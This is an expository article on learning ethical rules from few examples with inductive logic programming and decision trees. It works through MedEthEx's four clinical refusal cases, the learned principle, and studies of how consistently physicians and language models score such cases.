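# Learning ethical rules from few examples with inductive logic programming and decision trees

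## What it means to learn an ethical rule from examples

Learning an ethical rule from examples is a method in machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people. Experts judge a set of cases, and a program searches for a general rule that reproduces their judgements. The rule then determines the verdict in cases that nobody has judged. Two kinds of program produce rules that a person can read. Inductive logic programming (ILP) produces if-then rules in formal logic. Decision-tree learning produces a sequence of questions about a case, where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

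### The task

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried the method on one dilemma from medicine. A healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. She can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment on him is not an option.

In one of their cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. In their view, the worker should accept the refusal because the decision is fully the patient's own, even though he will probably die. In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he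 no longer has cancer, so the worker should try again to change his mind.

Each of these is a training case, or example. It consists of a description of a situation and a label, which is the verdict that the experts think correct. A rule is a general statement that assigns a verdict to every case meeting certain conditions. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple rule: if a patient is fully capable of consent and has reached the age of majority, doctors should follow the patient's treatment preferences. This rule fits the antibiotic case, but it has no condition for a refusal based on a factual mistake. A program that also has to reproduce the cancer verdict must therefore find a rule with more specific conditions.

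A symbolic rule learner is a program that learns an explicit rule or tree of this kind, rather than a set of numerical weights. A program that stored the two verdicts in a list could reproduce both but could not give one for a third patient. A rule is useful if it generalises, meaning that it gives correct verdicts on cases outside the training set.

A logic program ordinarily takes a rule and the facts of a case and deduces the verdict. ILP works in the opposite direction, inferring a rule from the facts, the verdicts and background knowledge that people supply in advance. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a logic programming tool for legal decisions, quotes the nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons, who held that induction is the inverse operation of deduction. Induction is riskier than deduction because many different rules can fit the same verdicts. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing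 its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) gives a stock example, in which the first rule that a learner draws from data on a bird called Tweety is that birds fly. Similarly, a learner that has seen only the antibiotic case could conclude "always accept a refusal", because that rule fits everything in its training set.

Anderson and colleagues therefore treat a learned rule as provisional. They collect dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer, have the program abstract a principle from them, test the principle on further cases, and refine it where its answers differ from those of ethicists. This back-and-forth between cases and principles comes from the philosopher John Rawls and is usually called reflective equilibrium.

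What a program learns from ethical examples depends on how people label them. Meier and colleagues point out that ethical situations rarely have an objectively correct solution, unlike tissue images that a pathologist labels as healthy or abnormal. They took their cases from published collections, and where a source suggested no answer, their ethics team estimated what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. A program trained on such labels learns to agree with committees, whose decisions may or may not be right. Anderson and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their system can learn a principle only as far as experts agree about particular dilemmas. How much they agree depends on the subject. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, observe that ethicists are deeply divided on some fundamental questions and that their expertise can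 itself be doubted, but that people largely agree about what counts as decent behaviour in ordinary situations.

### Two alternatives: writing the rule by hand and training a network

The alternative to learning a rule from examples is to write it down. Anderson and colleagues did this first, in a program called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. For each person and each action, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, on a scale from 2 down to −2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products to get a total for the action. For example, a very pleasant result (2) that is somewhat likely (0.5) for one person adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the total. The program selects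 the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

Nothing in JEREMY is learned. Its creators think a machine could follow JEREMY's ethical theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it calculates strictly and impartially. They object to the theory itself because, under it, killing one person to save five can be right, and most ethicists reject that conclusion.

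Designers of ethical machines still usually write the ethics by hand. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 49 papers describing 48 such machines, and in most of them the designers worked top-down, translating a theory or a set of guidelines into code. A machine built this way behaves predictably, and its designers need no new moral knowledge. But they must amend a rule for each exception, so a rule that people must follow strictly can grow extremely long. Two rules may also require opposite actions in the same situation.

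Learning from cases is the bottom-up approach. People judge situations instead of stating principles, which many find easier. Tolmeijer and colleagues list some of the difficulties: the labels have to be consistent, someone has to describe the right properties of each case in machine-readable form, and the program may still learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training data. They also classify inductive logic as both logical reasoning and learning. This fits the medical dilemma, where people decide beforehand which duties matter and the program learns only how those duties combine.

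A deep neural network also learns bottom-up from labelled cases, but the result is very different. Meier and colleagues describe such networks as thousands or even millions of artificial neurons in layers, joined by weighted connections. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual neurons, and usually nobody can work them out after training. Training also requires extremely large sets of examples, which is a serious obstacle in clinical ethics because experts have to collect, categorise and label each case by hand.

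Present-day chatbots rest on networks of this type. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) argues that they are still opaque, even though they can defend their answers in fluent prose. Citing 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, Meier notes that a chatbot's stated justification does not necessarily reflect why the model produced that answer. He discusses a test in which Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section. By Meier's reading, the reply treated overriding a refusal that endangers only the woman as ethically equivalent to overriding one that also endangers the baby. That was a 2023 model, and Meier warns against assuming that one model's faults carry over to its successors. A learned rule would still differ from a chatbot's justification, because the rule a reader inspects is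 the same one that produces the verdict. If the rule conflated the two situations, a reader could find the missing condition in it.

### Duties without a ranking

What should the learned rule be about? Most work in this line describes an action by the duties that it satisfies or violates. The idea goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross and his notion of a prima facie duty, a duty that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. In the account that Anderson and colleagues give of him, Ross lists seven, and allows that the list may change:

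- fidelity (keeping promises and agreements)
- reparation (making amends for wrongs one has done)
- gratitude (returning favours)
- justice (treating people as they deserve)
- beneficence (doing the most good)
- nonmaleficence (causing the least harm)
- self-improvement (developing one's own abilities)

Medicine has a shorter list of four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beneficence requires medical staff to promote their patients' welfare, and nonmaleficence requires them not to harm patients. Respect for autonomy protects patients' right to make informed decisions about their own bodies. Justice demands a fair distribution of healthcare resources. The principles are deliberately mid-level. Meier explains that they are meant to let people settle clinical questions without first settling whether actions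 should be judged by consequences or by duties.

Neither list contains a procedure for deciding between duties that conflict. In the antibiotic case, respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while beneficence and nonmaleficence favour trying again. As Anderson and colleagues read him, Ross holds that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good, but leaves other conflicts to intuition. They object that a person could then rationalise almost anything by claiming that whichever duty supports it matters most in that case.

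They argue that a good theory of right action should be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and that a list of duties with no decision procedure can fail all four requirements. The charge of inconsistency seems too strong. A prima facie duty only counts in favour of an action, so two duties that favour opposite actions do not contradict each other. The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer, since the healthcare worker still does not know what to do.

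No fixed ranking of the three duties gives the correct verdict in both cases above. The antibiotic verdict requires autonomy to outrank both of the other duties. In the cancer case, autonomy again favours accepting the refusal, though less strongly because the decision rests on a false belief, but the correct verdict is to try again. The rule therefore has to specify how much of one duty outweighs how much of another. Philosophers have no agreed formula for that, but they do agree on verdicts in particular cases, and the program learns from these by looking for a principle of precedence that they already follow.

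Anderson and colleagues used three of the four principles, leaving out justice. They had practical reasons for first trying the method in medicine, where conditions were favourable. Four principles are easier to handle than seven duties, healthcare workers usually have the information needed to judge how much an action affects each principle, and biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do.

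### Inductive, not integer

Meier and colleagues call this approach "integer logic programming" and attribute it to Anderson, Anderson and Armen. Anderson, Anderson and Armen call it "inductive-logic programming", as does the rest of the literature.

"Inductive" refers to reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. Integer programming, by contrast, is a branch of mathematical optimisation that finds the values that maximise or minimise some quantity under constraints, where some or all of the values must be whole numbers. Its most common form, integer linear programming, is also abbreviated ILP, which may explain the slip. The medical work also scores duties in whole numbers, which makes the wrong name look plausible at first. Optimisation is also used to learn readable models, as in Shati's dissertation, which applies combinatorial techniques to decision trees, but that is a separate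 line of work. Meier and colleagues are clearly describing inductive logic programming, and the misnomer does not affect their argument.

### Four claims about symbolic learners

That argument contains four claims about decision trees and inductive logic programming:

1. They can extract rules from relatively few examples.
2. Their rules are highly transparent, because one can express them in natural language.
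3. They work with true and false, so they struggle when data are not clear-cut.
4. Medical cases involve many factors that interact in complex ways, and accounting for all of them would take a very long list of convoluted rules.

Meier and colleagues make these claims in one paragraph, while explaining why they built their advisory program, METHAD, on a different technique. They cite a 2018 paper by Evans and Grefenstette for the third claim. Their evaluation does not test the claims, because it does not compare METHAD with a symbolic learner trained on the same cases. Each claim still needs testing against systems that people have built.

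Other work supports both favourable claims. MedEthEx, a program built by Anderson and colleagues, needed four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest of the 18 possible cases in its dilemma. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* says that the FOLD family of rule learners can learn from small datasets with accuracy comparable to deep learning. On transparency, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, hold that people find logic rules easy to understand, and they argue that trust in a machine is justified only if it can also explain its decisions. But 18 cases is a very small domain, and a rule about only three duties is especially easy to read.

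The third claim conflates unclear descriptions of a case with unclear verdicts on it. MedEthEx takes graded descriptions, with several levels of satisfaction and violation for each duty, and only its conclusion is yes or no. Grading the inputs more finely does not remove disagreement about the verdict.

The fourth claim bears on the second. METHAD takes twenty inputs per case, whereas MedEthEx weighs three duties. If a rule over twenty inputs runs to pages of conditions, clinicians may be unable to understand it as a whole even if they can read each line. A learner may also need many more examples to find such a rule.

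## How a moral case is turned into data

Before ILP or a decision-tree learner can use a patient's story, someone has to turn it into numbers or logical facts, and the learned rule can depend only on what that translation keeps. MedEthEx, the program that Anderson and colleagues trained on the refusal dilemma, needs very little data per case: two possible actions, three duties, and one whole number for each duty under each action.

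### The scoring scale

Accepting the refusal and trying again each get a separate score for three duties, which are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means it violates it.

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will likely prevent severe harm | This action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
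| +1 | This action will likely prevent some harm | This action will likely improve it somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will likely improve it | (never applies) |
| −1 | This action will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
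| −2 | This action will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | (never applies) |

Autonomy can only score −1, +1 or +2. The dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy, which excludes 0, and nobody forces the treatment on him, which excludes −2. Trying again always scores −1. The score for accepting his decision depends on whether it is fully autonomous, which requires meeting three criteria. The patient must sufficiently understand his situation and what will probably happen without treatment. He must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money. He must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears or values that will likely change over time.

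This step loses a lot of detail. Anderson and colleagues combine how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects into a single level, so death and the loss of a leg would presumably both count as severe harm. The scale also gives trying again to persuade the patient full credit for the good the treatment would do, although a second conversation does good only if the patient agrees, and a man with long-standing religious objections to medication probably won't.

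### The four training cases

Anderson and colleagues based the correct verdicts on the views of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote a book on the ethics of deciding for others, and of the ethicist on their own team. Their four training cases include the antibiotic case, where accepting is right, and the cancer case, where trying again is right.

In the virus case, a patient refuses a medication because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The virus has to run its course, and the medication could only relieve some of the symptoms. His decision is not fully autonomous, because it rests on false information, but the doctor should accept it because little is at stake.

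In the facial growth case, a patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and his career and social life have suffered. He refuses simple and safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor believes he is refusing out of depression and that the surgery could vastly improve his life, so she should try again to change his mind.

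The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Correct action | Scores for accepting | Scores for trying again | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, +3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 |
| Cancer | Try again | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, +4, −2 |

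A duty differential here is the correct action's score on a duty minus the other action's score on the same duty. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2, so the differential is −2 − 2 = −4. Beneficence also gives −4, and autonomy gives 2 − (−1) = 3. A duty favours the correct action if its differential is positive and the other action if it is negative.

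The numbers only rank levels within one duty and don't show how much one duty matters relative to another, so adding the three differentials does not produce the verdict. In the antibiotic case they sum to −5, yet accepting is right.

Each story also supplies a negative example, so four stories give the learner eight examples. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign, so (−4, −4, 3) becomes (4, 4, −3). The learner receives the new triple as a case in which the first action is not preferable to the second.

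### Why there are exactly 18 cases

The treatment might prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm. Accepting the refusal scores the negative of what trying again scores for preventing that harm, so nonmaleficence contributes only three possibilities. Beneficence also contributes three, because the patient could lose no benefit, some benefit or a significant benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases in total.

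The principle that MedEthEx learned from the four training cases gives a verdict on all 18. In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. In the nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, accepting is always right. The other nine come out as follows:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Significant benefit lost |
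|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (facial growth) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (cancer) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Accepting is therefore right in 11 cases (9 + 2), and trying again is right in the other 7. In two of the 18 cases, the treatment would neither prevent harm nor bring any benefit, so there is no real conflict.

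Anderson and colleagues plot the cases in a grid of 729 points, one for every combination of three integer differentials from −4 to +4. Most of these points cannot arise in the refusal dilemma. The 18 cases also exclude treatments that cause harm themselves, such as chemotherapy with severe side effects. The cancer story avoids this problem because its extra months are assumed to be relatively free of pain.

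### From questions to scores

A nurse can describe a new patient's case but has no scores for it, so MedEthEx has an interface that derives the scores from the user's answers to questions. Anderson and colleagues based the questions on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma. The interface uses one finite-state automaton for each duty. A finite-state automaton is a simple device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them depending on its input. In MedEthEx, the starting and intermediate states are questions, and the user's answers are the input. The final states are levels of satisfaction or violation of the duty, or requests for more information.

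The first question in an automaton for autonomy could be whether the patient understands what will happen without treatment. For the cancer patient the answer is no, and the automaton stops at +1 for accepting. If the answer is yes, the next question is about pressure from other people, followed by one about pain, medication and fear. Only a patient who passes every question gets +2. If the nurse does not know whether the family is pressuring the patient, the automaton stops at a request to find out.

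The questions probably make scoring more uniform, since every user has to consider the same points in the same order. Scoring still requires judgement, because all three criteria for autonomy contain the word "sufficiently", and somebody has to decide where to draw the line between some harm and severe harm.

### How much the scores decide

In 14 of the 18 cases, changing the autonomy score alone reverses the verdict. In the antibiotic case, for example, a scorer who regards the patient's religious belief as an irrational fear would give accepting the refusal +1 for autonomy instead of +2, and the same principle would then require the doctor to try again. The main moral question in this case is whether a religious refusal of life-saving medicine is fully autonomous, and the scorer has to answer it before applying the rule. In five of the nine cases where the refusal is not fully autonomous,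 changing either harm or benefit by one level can also reverse the verdict.

The cancer case shows how easily such a change could happen. Anderson and colleagues count the patient's loss of a few months of life under both nonmaleficence, because he would die sooner, and beneficence, because he would miss the chance of a somewhat longer life. Another scorer could reasonably treat this as one loss and enter it only under beneficence. Accepting the patient's refusal would then score 0, −1 and +1, as in the virus case, and under the rule the doctor should accept it, even though the patient wrongly believes that he no longer has cancer.

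The virus case raises a different problem, because the scores don't record how easily the worker could correct the patient's mistaken belief. Many doctors would want at least to tell him that the rumours are untrue, which takes a minute and puts no pressure on him. But trying again scores −1 for autonomy whether it means one sentence or an hour of persuasion.

Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, acknowledge that the earlier work assumed particular duties and ranges of scores, which biased the learner towards them. Their later program, GenEth, starts with no duties and adds them in dialogue with an ethicist, using contradictions between cases to find what is missing. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the description must be missing a difference between them, and the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a range.

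One example is a system that reminds patients to take their medication and has to decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses. If the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, the system should not notify anyone. If it would make debilitating symptoms vanish, it should. With benefit scored from −1 to +1, the two cases looked identical, so the user widened the range to run from −2 to +2. In another case, the benefit was again small, but the patient did not respond at all, and notifying was right. This contradicted the first case, so the user added a new feature, interaction with the patient.

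This check would also catch the alternative scoring of the cancer case, which gives it the same scores as the virus case but the opposite verdict. But the check works only where people already know the correct verdicts. An ethicist who knows that the two cases need different verdicts can adjust the description until their scores differ. A nurse scoring a new patient has no verdict to check her scores against, because she is using the program to get one.

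### How far two scorers agree

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a very similar encoding and measured how often physicians agreed on it. Their benchmark, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 clinical dilemmas with two possible recommendations each. For each of the four principles of biomedical ethics, a recommendation is tagged +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. Subtracting one recommendation's tags from the other's gives duty differentials between −2 and +2.

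A language model, GPT-5.2, tagged the cases first. Physicians then reviewed them and changed tags in 18 of the 50 cases they kept (36%). This is only a rough measure of the model's error. It makes the model look worse than it was, because a case counts among the 18 even if only one of its eight tags was changed. But the first reviewer saw the model's tags from the start and may have been inclined to keep them. The reviewers had also rejected 60 of the 110 candidate cases, some because the conflict did not map clearly onto the four principles.

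Eight physicians later retagged the cases, two or three to a case, without seeing the original tags or one another's. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the tags on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All eight had helped construct or approve the benchmark, so physicians new to it might agree less.

In 83% of the disagreements, one physician considered a principle neutral and another did not. The two ways of scoring the cancer case differ in this way, since only one treats the lost months as involving nonmaleficence. In the other 17% of disagreements, one physician thought a recommendation promoted a principle and another thought it violated that principle.

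Because the physicians disagree this much, there is no fixed standard for judging whether a language model's tags are right. The eight physicians agreed more often with the benchmark's tags (70%) than with one another, perhaps because they had worked on the benchmark.

The choice of tags also affected the conclusions. Chandak and colleagues used the tags and the decisions of 12 language models to infer how much weight each model gave to each principle. They then repeated the calculation with the same decisions, substituting the new tags wherever a majority of the physicians preferred them. The top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the ranking of all four principles stayed the same for only 2. The calculation was a statistical regression, so the result does not transfer directly to ILP or decision trees. But a rule learner can also produce a different rule when the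 same verdicts are attached to different differentials.

### Language models as scorers

Language models can also write logical facts. The 2026 paper *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models* describes a general scheme that uses the model as an "extraction oracle". The oracle takes a text and a predicate, which is a type of statement such as "patient X refuses treatment Y", and returns a set of candidate facts. A logic program then draws conclusions from these facts.

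*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a similar step for ethics. Gemma-4 31B, a language model, extracts moral dilemmas from a passage of text and writes the competing duties as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether logical constraints can all hold together. The model is prompted to make the two duties mutually exclusive where possible. For the refusal dilemma, such an encoding could express that the worker cannot both accept the refusal and try again. But an encoding with only yes-or-no duties would not distinguish some benefit from a significant one, which is the only difference between the virus case and the facial growth case.

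Translation errors are easier to measure in tax law, because each case has one correct answer. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code and 100 invented cases. For each case, the model had to write a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, to calculate the tax owed. Handwritten Prolog translations solve all the cases, so a wrong answer points to a fault in the model's translation.

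OpenAI's o3 got 75 cases right and 15 wrong, and its programs produced no usable answer in the other 10. GPT-5 got 53 right and 13 wrong and left 34 unanswered. Of the answers the programs produced, about one in six was wrong for o3 and about one in five for GPT-5. Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two separately generated programs agreed on it. This reduced o3's wrong answers from 15 to 9 but raised its unanswered cases to 26.

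These models had to translate both the tax rules and the facts of each case. Scoring a patient on a fixed scale doesn't require translating rules, so it would avoid errors from that source. However, tax cases don't require judgments like whether a fear is irrational. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a similar task that combined rules and facts. On 35 tax calculations chosen for difficulty, the older o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, with a margin of about 16 percentage points either way. Many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran without errors. Stronger models have appeared since both tests.

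A missing fact is sometimes easy to notice. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, language models translated texts into logic and a solver classified them. The solver labelled a substantial share of the cases neutral because it had insufficient information. On the scale for the refusal dilemma, however, 0 is an ordinary score. If a language model misses a harm in a patient's notes and enters 0 for nonmaleficence, the principle still applies and nothing signals the error, but the verdict may change from "try again" to "accept".

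*CPUNeSy* (2026) warns more generally that a model can misread a clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification. It recommends that applications show users the source evidence and indicate when the system has abstained. For the refusal dilemma, an application would show the sentence in the notes behind each score and distinguish "no harm" from "the notes do not mention harm".

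## How inductive logic programming learns an ethical rule

### The learning problem

An ILP system takes three inputs. The background knowledge B consists of facts and rules that people supply in advance. The positive examples E⁺ are statements that should follow from the learned rule, and the negative examples E⁻ are statements that should not. The system searches for a hypothesis H, a set of rules that meets two conditions:

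- H is complete, meaning that B and H together entail every example in E⁺.
- H is consistent, meaning that B and H together entail no example in E⁻.

In symbols, B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻. Rules and facts entail (⊨) a statement if the statement is true in every situation where they are all true. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) calls this setting "learning from entailment" and describes it as by far the most popular in the field.

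MedEthEx learns one relation, supersedes(A1, A2), which means action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. In the antibiotic case, supersedes(accept, try again) is a positive example and supersedes(try again, accept) is a negative one. The program represents each action by its three duty scores, so antibiotics and religion do not appear in the learned rule.

ILP systems usually write their rules as Horn clauses. A Horn clause has at most one conclusion, its head, and any number of conditions, its body, which must all hold. For example:

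```
pressured(P) :- urges_refusal(Q, P), heir(Q, P).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any person. A patient P counts as pressured if somebody, Q, urges P to refuse and stands to inherit from P. A Horn clause cannot conclude "accept or try again" and leave the choice open. ILP researchers accept this restriction because reasoning with unrestricted clauses takes far more computation.

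The clause about heirs also shows that ILP can express relationships that an ordinary table cannot. A table with one row per patient cannot represent Q unless someone thinks to add a column for such relatives. MedEthEx barely uses this ability because its scores already reduce each case to three numbers per action.

### Why not add up weighted duties?

Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because nobody knows what form the relationships between duties take, including whether the duties form an order or whether precedence among them is transitive. They also argue that linear weights are not expressive enough.

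No fixed weights on the three duties can fit all four training cases. Suppose the program multiplied the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy by weights n, b and a, and preferred an action whenever the sum was positive. The antibiotic case, with differentials (−4, −4, 3), requires 3a > 4(n + b). The cancer case, with (2, 2, −2), requires n + b > a. Together they give 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative, so that respecting a patient's autonomy would count against an action. The other two cases rule out a negative a, because the virus case requires a > b and the facial growth case requires 2b > a, which together make both b and a positive.

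This result depends on the even spacing of the scores. A sum would work if a fully autonomous refusal counted 10 in favour of accepting the refusal and any other refusal counted 2. Any harm would also have to count 3 in favour of trying again, a small lost benefit 1 and a significant lost benefit 3. But somebody would have to find those numbers, and a rule that sets lower bounds on each duty doesn't need them.

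The published MedEthEx principle contains no weights, and Anderson and colleagues explicitly reject choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. Dyoub and colleagues nevertheless describe MedEthEx as working this way.

### The learning procedure

Anderson, Anderson and Armen set out the procedure in a companion paper for the 2006 IAAI conference on applications of artificial intelligence. It has four steps:

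1. Start from the rule that any action supersedes any other. This rule covers every positive example, but it covers every negative one too.
2. For each training case, create a negative example by swapping the two actions.
3. While a clause covers a negative example, make it more specific, but only as much as necessary. The added conditions use a predicate called "favors", which compares the two actions on a single duty.
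4. Keep a clause once it covers no negative example. If some positive examples are still uncovered, begin another clause for them, and repeat until none remain.

The conference paper and the journal article number the training cases differently. The following calculation uses the journal article's order: antibiotic, virus, cancer and facial growth. It applies the procedure by hand, adding one case at a time. As in the article, conditions set a lower bound on each duty differential.

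In the antibiotic case, the positive example is (−4, −4, 3) and its swapped version is (4, 4, −3). Only a lower bound on autonomy can separate them, because the positive example has the lowest possible value on both nonmaleficence and beneficence. The loosest bound that excludes −3 is −2, so the first rule is "autonomy ≥ −2".

This rule gives the right answer for fully autonomous refusals. For any other refusal, accepting has an autonomy differential of 2 and trying again has −2. Both pass the test, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other.

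In the Virus story, the positive example is (0, −2, 2) and the negative is (0, 2, −2). The existing rule covers both, so the learner tightens the bound to "autonomy ≥ −1". In the refusal dilemma, this means the worker should accept every refusal, a conclusion both stories so far support.

**Cancer.** Now the positive example is (2, 2, −2) and the negative is (−2, −2, 2). The rule gets both of them wrong. No bound on autonomy can repair it, since the correct action does worse on autonomy than the incorrect one. The learner needs separate clauses:

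- For the antibiotic case, autonomy ≥ 3.
- For the virus case, nonmaleficence ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1.
- For the cancer case, nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2.

In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm.

The positive example for the facial growth case is (0, 4, −2). Surgery would prevent no harm on the scoring scale, so under the rule learned from three stories, the doctor would accept the refusal, which is wrong. The swapped example, (0, −4, 2), satisfies the clause for the virus case. The learner excludes it by adding "beneficence ≥ −3" to that clause, then creates a new clause for the growth, with beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2.

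The program's intermediate rules may have differed from these, but the calculation ends with exactly the four clauses that Anderson and colleagues published.

### The learned principle

MedEthEx's full principle is that A1 supersedes A2 if at least one of these four clauses is true. Each Δ is A1's score on a duty minus A2's score on that duty.

```
Δnonmaleficence ≥ -4  and  Δbeneficence ≥ -4  and  Δautonomy ≥  3
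Δnonmaleficence ≥ -1  and  Δbeneficence ≥ -3  and  Δautonomy ≥ -1
Δnonmaleficence ≥  1  and  Δbeneficence ≥ -4  and  Δautonomy ≥ -2
Δnonmaleficence ≥ -4  and  Δbeneficence ≥  3  and  Δautonomy ≥ -2
```

A bound of −4 has no effect, since no differential can be lower. The table translates the clauses into instructions for the refusal dilemma and shows how many of the 18 possible cases each clause covers that the clauses above it do not.

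| Clause learned for | Meaning in the refusal dilemma | New cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept a fully autonomous refusal, however much harm follows | 9 |
| Virus | Accept a refusal if no harm follows and the patient loses at most some benefit | 2 |
| Cancer | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm | 6 |
| Facial growth | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient would lose a significant benefit | 1 |

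The virus clause covers four cases, but the antibiotic clause already covers two of them because they involve fully autonomous refusals. The facial growth clause covers three cases. Two of these also involve harm, so the cancer clause already covers them, and the only new case is the facial growth story itself. The other three clauses cover 14 cases that were not in the training set.

Besides completeness, the check requires that the swapped versions of the 18 cases satisfy no clause, and none of them does. For a fully autonomous refusal, trying again has an autonomy differential of −3, which is too low for every clause. For the other refusals, the incorrect action fails to meet at least one bound in each clause. The principle therefore selects exactly one action in each case. This does not prove that the selected action is ethically right in the 14 untrained cases, because their verdicts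 come from the principle itself.

Every bound in the clauses that has any effect is one higher than some negative example's value on that duty. The virus clause requires beneficence of at least −3 because the swapped facial growth case has −4, and nonmaleficence of at least −1 because the swapped cancer case has −2. Anderson and colleagues describe the learner as greedily occupying the space around a positive example until it meets a negative one.

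Some clauses go further beyond the evidence than others. The antibiotic clause extends only to cases at least as favourable as the antibiotic case on every duty, and Anderson and colleagues regard this extension as common sense. The virus clause also covers cases less favourable than its own training case on all three duties. They call this "somewhat speculative" but defend it by arguing that the learner can modify the clause if it is found to cover a negative example.

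Four clauses are also the fewest that could work. Any clause made of lower bounds that covered both the cancer case (2, 2, −2) and the facial growth case (0, 4, −2) would also cover the swapped virus case (0, 2, −2), which is a negative example. A clause covering any other pair of stories would likewise cover a negative example.

### Applying the principle to a new patient

Suppose a patient in severe pain refuses stitches, and without them the wound will probably become mildly infected. Because of the pain, his refusal is not fully autonomous. The stitches would prevent some harm but would not otherwise improve his life. Accepting his refusal scores −1 for preventing harm, 0 for improving his life and +1 for respecting his autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +1, 0 and −1.

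MedEthEx uses resolution, an automatic theorem-proving method, to test whether supersedes(try again, accept) follows from its principle. The differentials are (2, 0, −2), which satisfy the cancer clause. For supersedes(accept, try again), the differentials are (−2, 0, 2), which satisfy no clause. Autonomy is too low for the antibiotic clause, nonmaleficence is too low for the virus and cancer clauses, and beneficence is too low for the facial growth clause. The program therefore recommends trying again.

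Logic programming ordinarily treats a statement as false if it does not follow from the rules and facts. Because of this convention, called the closed world assumption, the learner never needs a separate set of rules for when an action is not preferable.

### Where the principle breaks down

Anderson and colleagues hoped to find out whether the principle also worked in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. A count over their full grid of 729 differentials suggests that it would often fail. For 151 of them, the clauses make each action preferable to the other, which a principle of precedence should never do. For the rest, the clauses make exactly one action preferable.

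In a choice that does not involve autonomy, suppose the first action prevents severe harm that the second would cause, while the second secures a significant benefit that the first would forgo. The differentials are (4, −4, 0) in one direction and (−4, 4, 0) in the other. The cancer clause favours preventing the harm, and the facial growth clause favours securing the benefit.

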